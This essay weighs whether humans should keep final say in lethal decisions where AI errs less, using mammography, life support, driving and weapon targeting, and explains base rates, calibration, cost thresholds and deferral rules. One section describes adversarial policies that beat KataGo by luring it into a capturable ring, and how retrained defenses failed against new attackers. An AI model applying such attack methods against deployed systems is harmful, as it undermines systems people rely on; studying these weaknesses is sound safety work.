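# Whether a human should stay in life-and-death decisions that AI makes more accurately

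## The question, the cases and the ways a human can be involved

In some narrow tasks, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make fewer errors than the trained people who usually do the work, and in some of those tasks an error can kill. Hospitals, car makers and armed forces must then choose whether the system, a person or some combination of the two should decide. They customarily give a person the final decision for legal, moral and safety reasons, which is easy to accept as long as the person is also the better judge.

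In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) present an experiment on recognizing objects in road traffic, which both drivers and self-driving cars have to do. People working under time limits of five to ten seconds got 22.1% of their judgments wrong, compared with 11.3% for an image-recognition network trained on 15,000 labeled street images. If the next object is a pedestrian, the risk of a mistake is, on these figures, about twice as high when the person decides, but leaving the decision to the network means that no human has judged a situation in which someone may die. Söffker and Shyshova see a conflict between the best technical solution and the arrangement they regard as morally justifiable, in which a human makes the final decision.

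The gap is less certain than it looks, partly because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of answers that were wrong. The network's figure is one minus its mean average precision, a score for how well a detector finds and labels objects across many confidence settings. One odd result also raises the human average considerably. People given ten seconds were wrong 38% of the time, compared with 15% for those given six or eight. Without the ten-second condition, the human figure would be about 17%. But the conflict arises whenever the machine is more accurate, whatever the size of the gap.

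### Narrow tasks and two kinds of error

A narrow task has a fixed kind of input and a fixed kind of answer, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a cancer. Deciding how to care for a patient is not a narrow task. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), developers usually build a system for a narrow task by collecting past inputs with the right answers, known as the ground truth, and training a model to reproduce those answers, hoping that it will also get new inputs right. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "narrow AI" for such systems, whose knowledge is as limited as their task. A general-purpose model can also do a narrow task, so "narrow" here describes the task, not the system.

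The method needs a ground truth, and some life-and-death questions have a better one than others. A biopsy or a few years of waiting will usually settle whether a patient had cancer at the time of a mammogram. Whether a person in a war zone is a lawful target is harder to verify. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, calling someone a combatant takes a judgment about context and values that no formula fully captures.

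A system that looks for something can go wrong in two ways. A false positive flags something that is not there, as when software marks a healthy breast as suspicious. A false negative misses something that is, as when the software passes an image with a tumor in it. Two rates measure how well a test avoids these errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). If 100 women have cancer and the test flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.
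- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives). If 1,000 women are healthy and the test clears 950 of them, its specificity is 95%.

Sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with the first radiologist to read each image, using 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of the UK's National Health Service. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the system and 43.7% for the radiologists. (Both figures look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for many later cancers to show up.) Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the radiologists. The system would therefore find 104 more cancers per 1,000 women with cancer and wrongly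 flag 9 more women per 1,000 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to five percentage points, and the loss in specificity was 0.9 points.

An AI system that looks for cancer in medical images typically gives each image a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an image counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. So anyone who claims that a system errs less than people has to say which errors and which people they mean. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a commercial system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists when it read images on its own, while the other 39% did at least as well as the system.

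### Four cases

**Reading a screening mammogram.** Most women invited for screening have no symptoms, and radiologists read hundreds of images a week, nearly all normal. A false alarm causes a healthy woman anxiety and can lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure, while a missed cancer may surface only between screenings, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. The decision is rarely lethal by itself. There is usually time for a second look, and many programs already have two radiologists read every image.

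**Withdrawing life support.** When a patient is unconscious in intensive care, for example after a cardiac arrest, doctors have to predict whether the patient will wake up. If they wrongly predict no recovery and stop treatment, a patient who would have recovered dies. Wrongly predicting recovery may leave the patient for weeks or years in a condition that he or she would have refused. The prediction is a narrow task, but the decision to stop treatment also depends on what the patient would have wanted, which a brain scan can't show.

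**Driving a car.** The software makes decisions many times a second, and most leave no time to consult anyone. A wrong decision can injure or kill the people in the car, as well as pedestrians and other drivers who had no say in whether software was driving. A false negative might be a failure to detect a cyclist. A false positive can also hurt people, for example if the car brakes hard for a shadow and a truck hits it from behind.

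**Selecting a person as a target.** In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson imagines a drone that recognizes enemy combatants by their uniforms and is allowed to shoot them with a rifle, with no human involved in either step. If it chooses the wrong target, it kills someone protected by the laws of war, such as a civilian or a wounded or surrendering soldier, or a soldier on its own side. If it fails to identify an enemy combatant, that combatant may go on to kill. People also make these mistakes without software. Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Ranger platoon that fought in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*.

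Targeting differs from the other cases in that even a correct decision kills someone who would otherwise have lived. It also differs from most of what autonomous weapons do now, which is attack objects. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on July 6, 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control flew toward fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. The software was not searching for people, so being better at telling soldiers from civilians would not have saved them.

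### In the loop, on the loop, off the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a typical definition, human input in the decision process "at some level", is so vague as to be practically meaningless. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate. A radiologist who has to sign off every recall is in the loop, and so is a soldier whose weapon will not fire until he authorizes the target. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read mammograms with AI support, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they found 29% more cancers while their reading workload fell by 44%. That result is for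 radiologists and software together, whereas the British figures above are for software alone. The definition requires only that a person approve each decision, so someone who clicks "approve" without looking is still in the loop.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ships' close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, often work this way, with an operator who can cancel or suspend the attack. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation presents the change from requiring approval to allowing a veto as one more small step. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, so a human who does nothing now allows the action instead of preventing it.

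A human off the loop neither approves nor watches individual decisions. Simpson's drone is an example, and a landmine, which the ICRC counts among autonomous weapons, is a crude one. Automatic emergency braking also belongs here, because the brakes act before the driver could step in.

The term "autonomous weapon" applies to more than one of these roles. It means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ship's missile defense fits this definition whether or not an operator is watching. Definitions vary, however, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a serious gap in American policy.

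A fourth role, which the loop vocabulary tends to hide, belongs to the person who sets the rules and the error limits before anyone uses the system. This rule-setter decides whether to use the system, for which cases, and how many errors of each kind to accept. In breast screening, the rule-setter picks the cut-off score. For emergency braking, it may be an engineer who chooses how readily the brakes respond, perhaps within a range set by law. In war, the role falls to a commander. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which person or object will trigger it, the ICRC holds that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time.

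The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list a similar role, the "human in command", beside the human in the loop and on the loop. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains it as the ability to decide when and how to use a system, including not using it, and how much discretion people keep while it runs. Baum and Laux class the same activity as an "anticipatory" form of human on the loop, provided that the person can revise the limits in light of what the system does. They also count people who review the logs every week as on the loop. The difference is partly one of labels, but it matters for individual decisions, because a weekly audit may improve next month's decisions but comes too late for the person harmed by today's. On the definitions used here, a system with only a rule-setter and a weekly auditor has its human off the loop.

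The proviso about revision matters in practice. When the British mammogram study moved from stored images to a trial run at 12 sites, where the system did not influence care, the new data differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-off needed resetting. A rule-setter who never revised the cut-off would have been enforcing the wrong error limits.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes on its own in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route and off the loop for the braking, although she may have set the braking sensitivity beforehand. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which of its decisions is meant.

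### Three positions

Some hold that a human must make every lethal decision, however accurate the machine. The heads of the United Nations and the ICRC took this position on weapons in a joint appeal, reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the call for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people.

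Others hold that whoever decides more accurately should decide, human or machine. Few say this so flatly about weapons, but some cite accuracy when they argue against banning autonomous ones. *Killer robots vs human soldiers*, in Maclean's, quotes Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, who objected to a ban because robots might in some settings identify military targets better than people can. In Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman warn that a ban could rule out weapons that are more precise and do less harm to civilians.

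A third view puts human judgment into design and monitoring rather than into each decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) partly takes this view, extending human involvement to requirements, development, deployment and governance, but it also keeps human control during use. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work where a system acts too fast or too opaquely for anyone to catch individual bad decisions.

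A person can hold different views about the four cases. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nearly everyone wants a human in the loop for launching nuclear weapons, and the human they have in mind is usually Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile alarm to be false and did not pass it on. Many of the same people are content to let a car brake by itself.

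## What a win rate or an accuracy figure measures

A choice between a person and a machine usually starts with a number, such as the share of games a program wins or the share of scans it reads correctly. This number is easiest to understand in the board game Go, where two players take turns placing stones and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

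### How AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of neural network inside AlphaGo. A policy network proposes candidate moves, and a value network predicts the winner from a given position. To train the value network, the researchers had a policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. They labeled each position +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and the value network learned to predict this label. A prediction of +0.8 amounts to a 90% chance of winning, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

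During a game, AlphaGo also searched ahead. It evaluated the last position in each line of play by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. It then averaged these evaluations over all the lines that began with the same move, and played the move its search had visited most often.

The margin of victory had no effect, because a win by half a point and a win by fifty both counted as +1. Simpson gives the example of a choice between a 90% chance of a narrow win and an 89% chance of a large one. AlphaGo takes the narrow win, because its expected score is 0.80 and the large win's is 0.78. Many human players would go for the larger lead, partly because they enjoy crushing an opponent and partly because a large lead is usually safe. Simpson suspects that AlphaGo found some of its surprising moves in positions where that rule of thumb fails.

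The estimate also depends on who is playing. The value network learned from games in which the same policy played both sides, so its 90% means nine wins in ten games of that kind, not a 90% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge, where players normally avoid such moves. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October. He recalled first thinking, "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." AlphaGo won the game, and Fan Hui later said that the move had made all the earlier stones work together. But when AlphaGo played it, the people best qualified to judge it would have advised against it. A commander who gets a strange recommendation from an AI system is in the same position, with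 lives at stake.

People often cite the 1 in 10,000 odds of a human playing move 37, a figure based on AlphaGo's data. The figure measures how surprising the move was, and surprising moves can be good or terrible. Google reported the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game 4, the only game he won.

Game programs have since become much stronger but not much easier to follow. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, point out that a chess engine's evaluation shows which move it rates highest but not the ideas behind that rating. They asked eight language models to explain the choices of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, and scored each explanation by how well it separated good positions from bad ones that the model had not seen. The best score was 17% when they simply asked for an explanation and 30% with a method they designed for the task.

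### What Go supplies and other decisions may not

AlphaGo's win rate is easy to trust because Go is an unusually well-defined problem. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) set out the terms before the first game: Chinese rules, two hours for each player, and 7.5 points for the player who moves second, with the half point making a tie impossible. Each player's only goal is to win, and anyone who can count can check the result. A program can also practice at little expense and without hurting anyone. AlphaGo Zero, a successor, played 4.9 million games against itself, according to Simpson.

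A win rate or an accuracy figure measures how often a system reaches its goal, so it is of little use to someone who has a different goal. An army wants several things, such as taking a town, keeping its soldiers alive and sparing the people who live there. A 90% chance of a narrow victory may be worse than an 89% chance of a decisive one if the narrow victory leads to another year of fighting. Doctors and patients also have to weigh a longer life against a bearable one. Simpson regards the choice of what a program should maximize as a minor design decision in Go but a highly consequential one outside it.

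Practice is also harder to get, so developers use simulations. In 2020 the US military research agency DARPA matched an algorithm against an Air Force pilot in simulated F-16 fighters, and the algorithm won 5–0. It favored head-on shots, which human pilots avoid because of the risk of collision and which training rules forbid, but a crash in the simulator would kill nobody. Afina (2020), in *Rage Against the Algorithm*, adds that the algorithm had complete information about the situation, which no pilot has in combat, and that the contest did not test whether it could keep its strikes within the law. The score shows little more than that the algorithm flew better than the pilot in that simulator.

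### Why a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags

A system that searches many people for a few can be highly accurate and still flag mostly the wrong people, a problem with no equivalent in Go. Suppose that a system examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 combatants and misses 10. Of the 9,900 other people, it correctly clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990. Although the system is 90% accurate, only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags, or 8.3%, are combatants. This share is called the positive predictive value.

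| Among 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants | Sensitivity and specificity 90% | Sensitivity and specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Combatants missed | 10 | 1 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Others correctly cleared | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 ÷ 1,080 = 8.3% | 99 ÷ 198 = 50% |

At 99% and 99%, a flag is still no better than a coin toss. The reason is the base rate. There are 99 times as many non-combatants as combatants, so even a small error rate among them produces a large number of false positives. The general formula is:

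positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Raising the first system's specificity improves its positive predictive value much more than raising its sensitivity. Increasing only the sensitivity to 99% lifts the value from 8.3% to 9.1%, while increasing only the specificity to 99% lifts it to 47.6%. To be right about nine in ten of the people it flags, a system with 99% sensitivity could wrongly flag only 11 of the 9,900 others, which is a specificity of about 99.9%.

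The same system does far better where combatants are common. If half of the 10,000 are combatants, the version with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 4,500 of them and 500 others, so its positive predictive value is 90%. Checking people who have just fired from a trench is therefore a different task from scanning a whole population, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza, even if the software is identical. In war, nobody knows the base rate. If there were 50 combatants among the 10,000, the positive predictive value would be 4.3% instead of 8.3%, and users could not tell from the system's output alone.

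The same arithmetic applies in medicine. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) imagine software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They argue that when it flags a patient, the doctor can't tell from those figures whether the patient is sick or has been wrongly flagged. That is true, but a base rate would help the doctor judge how likely the flag is to be right. If 5% of the patients have pneumonia, a flag is right one time in three, and if half of them do, it is right nine times in ten. Toma and Yusupov accept that a model can give a useful probability for one patient, but they object to treating it as certainty.

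### From the test to the field

Sensitivity and specificity can change when a system leaves the laboratory. Afina describes a Google Health algorithm for finding diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The algorithm had learned from high-quality scans and was over 90% accurate in the laboratory. In use, it rejected more than a fifth of scans as too poor to read, and screening took at least as much time and money as before. The accuracy figure could have stayed above 90% despite these rejections, because a rejected scan doesn't count as a wrong answer.

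Sometimes a system learns the wrong thing. Toma and Yusupov cite research on software that seemed to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on incidental features of the images, and failed at new hospitals. They also cite a systematic review of radiology algorithms tested on data from outside the place where they were developed. Most did at least somewhat worse on that data, and many did worse by a margin that matters to patients. In another case, classifiers trained on wrist X-rays from patients of all ages lost most of their specificity on children, whose bones still have growth plates.

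The laboratory figures described a particular set of images, and the next hospital had different ones, so the drop in accuracy there doesn't show that the figures were false. A buyer can measure the drop by running the system on local cases without letting it influence care, as the British mammogram researchers did before they reset their cut-off. An army can test a system on its own soldiers and on actors, but it can't test it in advance under the conditions of the next war.

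### Who decides which answers are correct

Any accuracy figure compares answers with a key, and for many tasks the key is what experts said. AlphaGo's first policy network, for example, learned from the games of strong human players, and Silver and colleagues report that it predicted the expert's move in 57% of new positions. They call this figure accuracy, but it measures agreement with people. By that standard, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was an error, because an expert would not have played it. Scoring against such a key can show that a machine is as good as the experts who wrote it, but any answer better than theirs counts as wrong.

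Experts also disagree with one another. Press and Golubev showed 15 titled chess players pairs of explanations and asked which better explained why a position favored one side. When two players judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If one player's choices were the answer key, another player of similar standing would score about 63%, so it would be hard to interpret a program's score of 70%.

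Replacing the experts with more software doesn't obviously help. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five general-purpose models read the same CT scan of a head and then graded one another's readings. One model interpreted the scan as a recent stroke with swelling and another as an old stroke with shrunken tissue, findings that call for opposite treatment. This was a single scan, but it shows why an answer key needs some basis other than the judges' own readings. Targeting often has no such independent basis. If an attacker counts every dead man of fighting age as a combatant, its measured accuracy will be high even if many of those men were civilians.

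### Whether 90% means nine times in ten

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. French's *War and Technology* discusses an imagined application that warns a soldier that three men one kilometer away have a 59% chance of being hostile. The figure is meaningful only if the application is well calibrated, meaning that about 59 in 100 of the groups it rates at 59% are in fact hostile. To check that, somebody would have to find out whether many such groups were hostile, including those the soldiers left alone.

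A system can be well calibrated without being informative. In the population of 10,000 with 100 combatants, a system that gives every person a 1% chance of being a combatant is perfectly calibrated, but the soldier can't use its estimates to distinguish combatants from everyone else.

In its one loss to Lee, AlphaGo was in a losing position for several moves before its estimated chance of winning dropped. Its decisive mistake was move 79, in reply to Lee's move 78. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network's estimate was around 70% at that point and dropped only at move 87. One game can't prove bad calibration, since a player with a true 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten.

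Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was running at a setting that makes it much stronger than any human. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones. KataGo's predictions were much better in games against itself. The accuracy of its estimates therefore depended on the kind of opponent, and a user could not tell from the estimate alone that the opponent had changed.

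### Opponents who adapt

The program that beat KataGo was bad enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. Its one trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring. Wang and colleagues let the program query KataGo's network but did not let it see the network's internal settings, and they trained it with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Giving KataGo more time to think helped, but with ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

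KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether such defenses last. A new attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that had more than a year of this training, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The final defender did well against every earlier attacker, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power beat it in 81% of games at a lower search setting. Changing the type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. The researchers note that a human beginner can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

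None of KataGo's ordinary results revealed this weakness, which went unnoticed for years while professionals used the program to study. This is probably the most worrying finding here for weapons, because an enemy has every reason to look for such a weakness. French expects people to adapt as soon as an army fields a new system, and to exploit its weaknesses once they know it. She also recalls that MIT researchers altered an image of a turtle so that Google's image-recognition software labeled it a rifle. Tumors don't adapt to evade a radiologist's software, so last year's accuracy figure is a better guide to this year's performance for mammograms than for battles.

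### One correct answer and sixteen

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Most tests give a model one try per question and report the average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency instead, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer every variant correctly on all four tries, which makes sixteen correct answers in all.

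On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When all sixteen answers in a group had to be correct, they passed 85.8% of the groups on average. Small differences on the first measure became large ones on the second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole groups, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. If errors were independent, the drop would be even larger, and GPT-6.2 Astra would pass only about 70% of the groups. The models did better than that because their errors cluster. Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

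Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, especially misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Setting Gemini 4 Carbon to reason less lowered its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

The percentages don't apply directly to software that reads mammograms or drives a car. Kelly and colleagues tested general-purpose models, on questions chosen because some model had already failed them. Software for a narrow task often gives the same output every time it gets the same image, so repeating the question would reveal nothing. The close variants are more relevant, because someone who relies on such software needs to know whether its answer would hold if the camera angle were slightly different or an object were partly hidden. An average over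 one photograph of each scene doesn't measure that.

### Errors that every copy repeats

If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1%. In practice they will both miss more than that, because some tumors are hard for anyone to see. But copies of a program that misses 10% will all miss the same 10% when given the same images, however many copies there are. A hospital system that replaces many radiologists with one program could therefore lower its average error rate and still miss one type of tumor at every hospital at once.

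Different programs can share a flaw too. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without computer help. Other human players have since used the strategy against several other programs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle. They had very little trouble with the other three variants.

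In tests by Kelly and colleagues, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the models showed the reverse order. A hospital can't learn from an average error rate whether a second reader, human or AI, would catch the first one's mistakes.

### How well anyone has measured people

Someone who favors the machine can fairly reply that human judgment has rarely been held to such standards. Nobody publishes the positive predictive value of soldiers' judgments. A sentry with 90% sensitivity and specificity would also be wrong about eleven of every twelve people he picked out, and he would leave no log showing his errors. Radiologists tire, doctors are confident in wrong diagnoses, and an enemy can fool a soldier as well as a sensor.

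*Humanity's First Exam* is a small example of the imbalance. Four people each answered the original question in each group once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The models' single-try scores are higher, but they also cover the variants, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The selection also favored people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. No one asked the people the same question sixteen times, and they would probably have made occasional mistakes if someone had.

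For war, hardly any comparison of human and machine accuracy exists. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers because fear and rage can overwhelm soldiers, and he cites surveys in which soldiers admitted to unethical views about those laws. French answers that this compares real people with theoretical robots, and that violations are the exception in well-disciplined units. Neither the surveys of attitudes nor French's claim about violations provides an error rate. French also tells of a US Marine colonel in Somalia who refused to shoot at three tanks that had turned their guns toward his unit, even though everyone around him was shouting for the order to fire. Children climbed out of the tanks. But there is no count of how often officers in similar positions fired, or how often holding fire got soldiers killed.

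The reply is right that a machine shouldn't have to meet a standard that no one applies to the person it would replace. But it doesn't show that the machine is better, because the unmeasured human error rate could be high or low. People and software can be compared when they have judged the same cases, as in the British mammogram study. Hospitals could make such comparisons more often. Armies could at least test soldiers and software on the same recorded scenes, ideally ones where the truth was later established.

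### What a figure has to state

Suppose a supplier offers a system that identifies combatants with 99% accuracy. Among the 10,000 people in the earlier example, a system with 99% sensitivity and specificity gives 9,900 correct answers. A system that never flags anybody also gives 9,900, because it is right about all 9,900 non-combatants. The buyer can't tell the two apart from the accuracy figure.

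A supplier should report a system's sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the base rate in the tests. The buyer can use these to work out how many flags will be right where the system will operate, even if the base rate there is quite different. The supplier should also state where and when the developers collected the test cases, how many the system declined to answer, and who decided the right answers. If the system reports probabilities, the buyer needs to see how often its answers were correct at each level of confidence. For a weapon, the buyer also needs to know whether a capable team has tried to defeat this version of the system and what happened. If the supplier compares the system with people, it should state the conditions they worked under and whether they judged the same cases.

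Two systems with the same error rates can make very different errors. French gives the example of a triage system that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of one sex or race, and she thinks it would be unethical to use. She also describes a case she admits is unscientific, in which a summer camp's software picked out photographs of each camper for the parents. It picked six for her child, and four were correct, a positive predictive value of 67%. She found 61 herself, so the software's sensitivity was about 7%. One of its two mistakes was a picture of trees, which no parent would make and which a parent checking the six photographs would spot at once. The 57 missing photographs are harder to notice, and whether they matter more than the trees depends on what the parent wanted the photographs for.

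## How to calculate when a machine should decide

An army that wants a system to identify and shoot combatants by itself has to set three thresholds. The case threshold is how confident the system must be about one person before it shoots. The system threshold is how well it must perform over thousands of decisions before it replaces the soldiers who make them now. The testing threshold is how much evidence the army needs to conclude that the system performs that well. Someone who says "It's 99% accurate, so let it decide" is treating the three thresholds as one. A weapon that shoots only when it is 99% confident may still do worse than soldiers if its confidence is badly calibrated. Even if a weapon does better than soldiers, its record may be too short for anyone to know.

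### How sure to be about one person

Let p be the probability that a man is a combatant. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here killing someone who is not a combatant, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here leaving a combatant alone. Shooting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Shooting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

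act if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as a missed combatant, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Someone who insists on 99.9% is treating one wrongful killing as equal to 999 missed combatants.

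In breast screening, by contrast, a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a doctor should recall for another scan any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The positive predictive value of 8.3% in the earlier example is just below that threshold, but far below the one for shooting someone.

The threshold applies to each person separately, so a system can meet it on average and still breach it in individual cases. Suppose an army requires at least a 91% chance that a person is a combatant before its system shoots, and 91% of the people it shoots are combatants. Some of them may have had a 99% chance of being combatants and others only 60%, and under that rule the system should not have shot the second group.

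Doctors have used this calculation for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This equals H ÷ (H + B), with H replacing C_FP and B replacing C_FN.

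Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own values to the calculation. Suppose an untreated disease causes a serious complication in 20% of patients, a drug prevents half of these complications, and the drug seriously harms 2% of those who take it. If the patient thinks the two harms are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2), or 20%. If she thinks the drug's harm is twice as bad as the complication, the threshold rises to 40%. Two patients with the same scan and the same 30% chance of disease can therefore reasonably choose differently, and a more accurate scanner would not remove the disagreement.

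They also warn against counting the same outcome twice. When a patient has already had a blood clot, another clot is both the event doctors want to prevent and the event that defines the new disease. Doctors should then take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. If a drug halves that risk and seriously harms 2% of patients, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 4%. A hospital that programmed the 20% threshold into its software for these patients would fail to treat many who should have the drug.

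### When to pass a case to a person

A machine can answer yes, answer no, or abstain and leave the case to someone else. The classic rule for when to abstain is Chow's, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of c. If p is the probability that yes is correct, the machine answers yes when p is above 1 − c, answers no when p is below c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, it decides alone when p is above 80% or below 20%.

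*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the machine has the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. The rule can still work with inexact probabilities, because it depends only on which side of a cut-off the probability falls. With c at 0.2, the machine should decide alone whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But if it reports 96% when the true probability is 60%, it will decide alone when it should have asked a human.

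When one error is worse than the other, the range of probabilities in which the machine should consult a soldier becomes lopsided. Suppose a wrongful killing counts as 99 units of harm, a missed combatant as 1, and the delay from consulting a soldier as 0.5. The machine should then shoot without asking only if the probability that the target is a combatant is above 99.5%, hold fire without asking if it is below 50%, and ask in between. Doctors have a similar third option: ordering another test. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, one above which a test is worth doing and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

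According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Chow's rule in effect assumes that whoever receives the case always gets it right. Methods known as "learning to defer" also count the person's mistakes. Suppose that consulting a person carries a penalty of 0.2, on a scale where an error is 1, and that the person gets 15% of such cases wrong. Passing the case on then carries an average penalty of 0.35, so the machine should decide whenever its own chance of error is below 35%. If the person gets 30% wrong, the average penalty rises to 0.5, the same as if the machine guessed between two options. Researchers are still refining these methods, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) connects a new one to Chow's rule.

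This calculation uses the person's error rate on the cases the machine hands over, which is probably higher than the person's average. A blurred image, for example, is hard for a radiologist too. A hospital that uses the radiologist's overall error rate instead will hand over too many cases.

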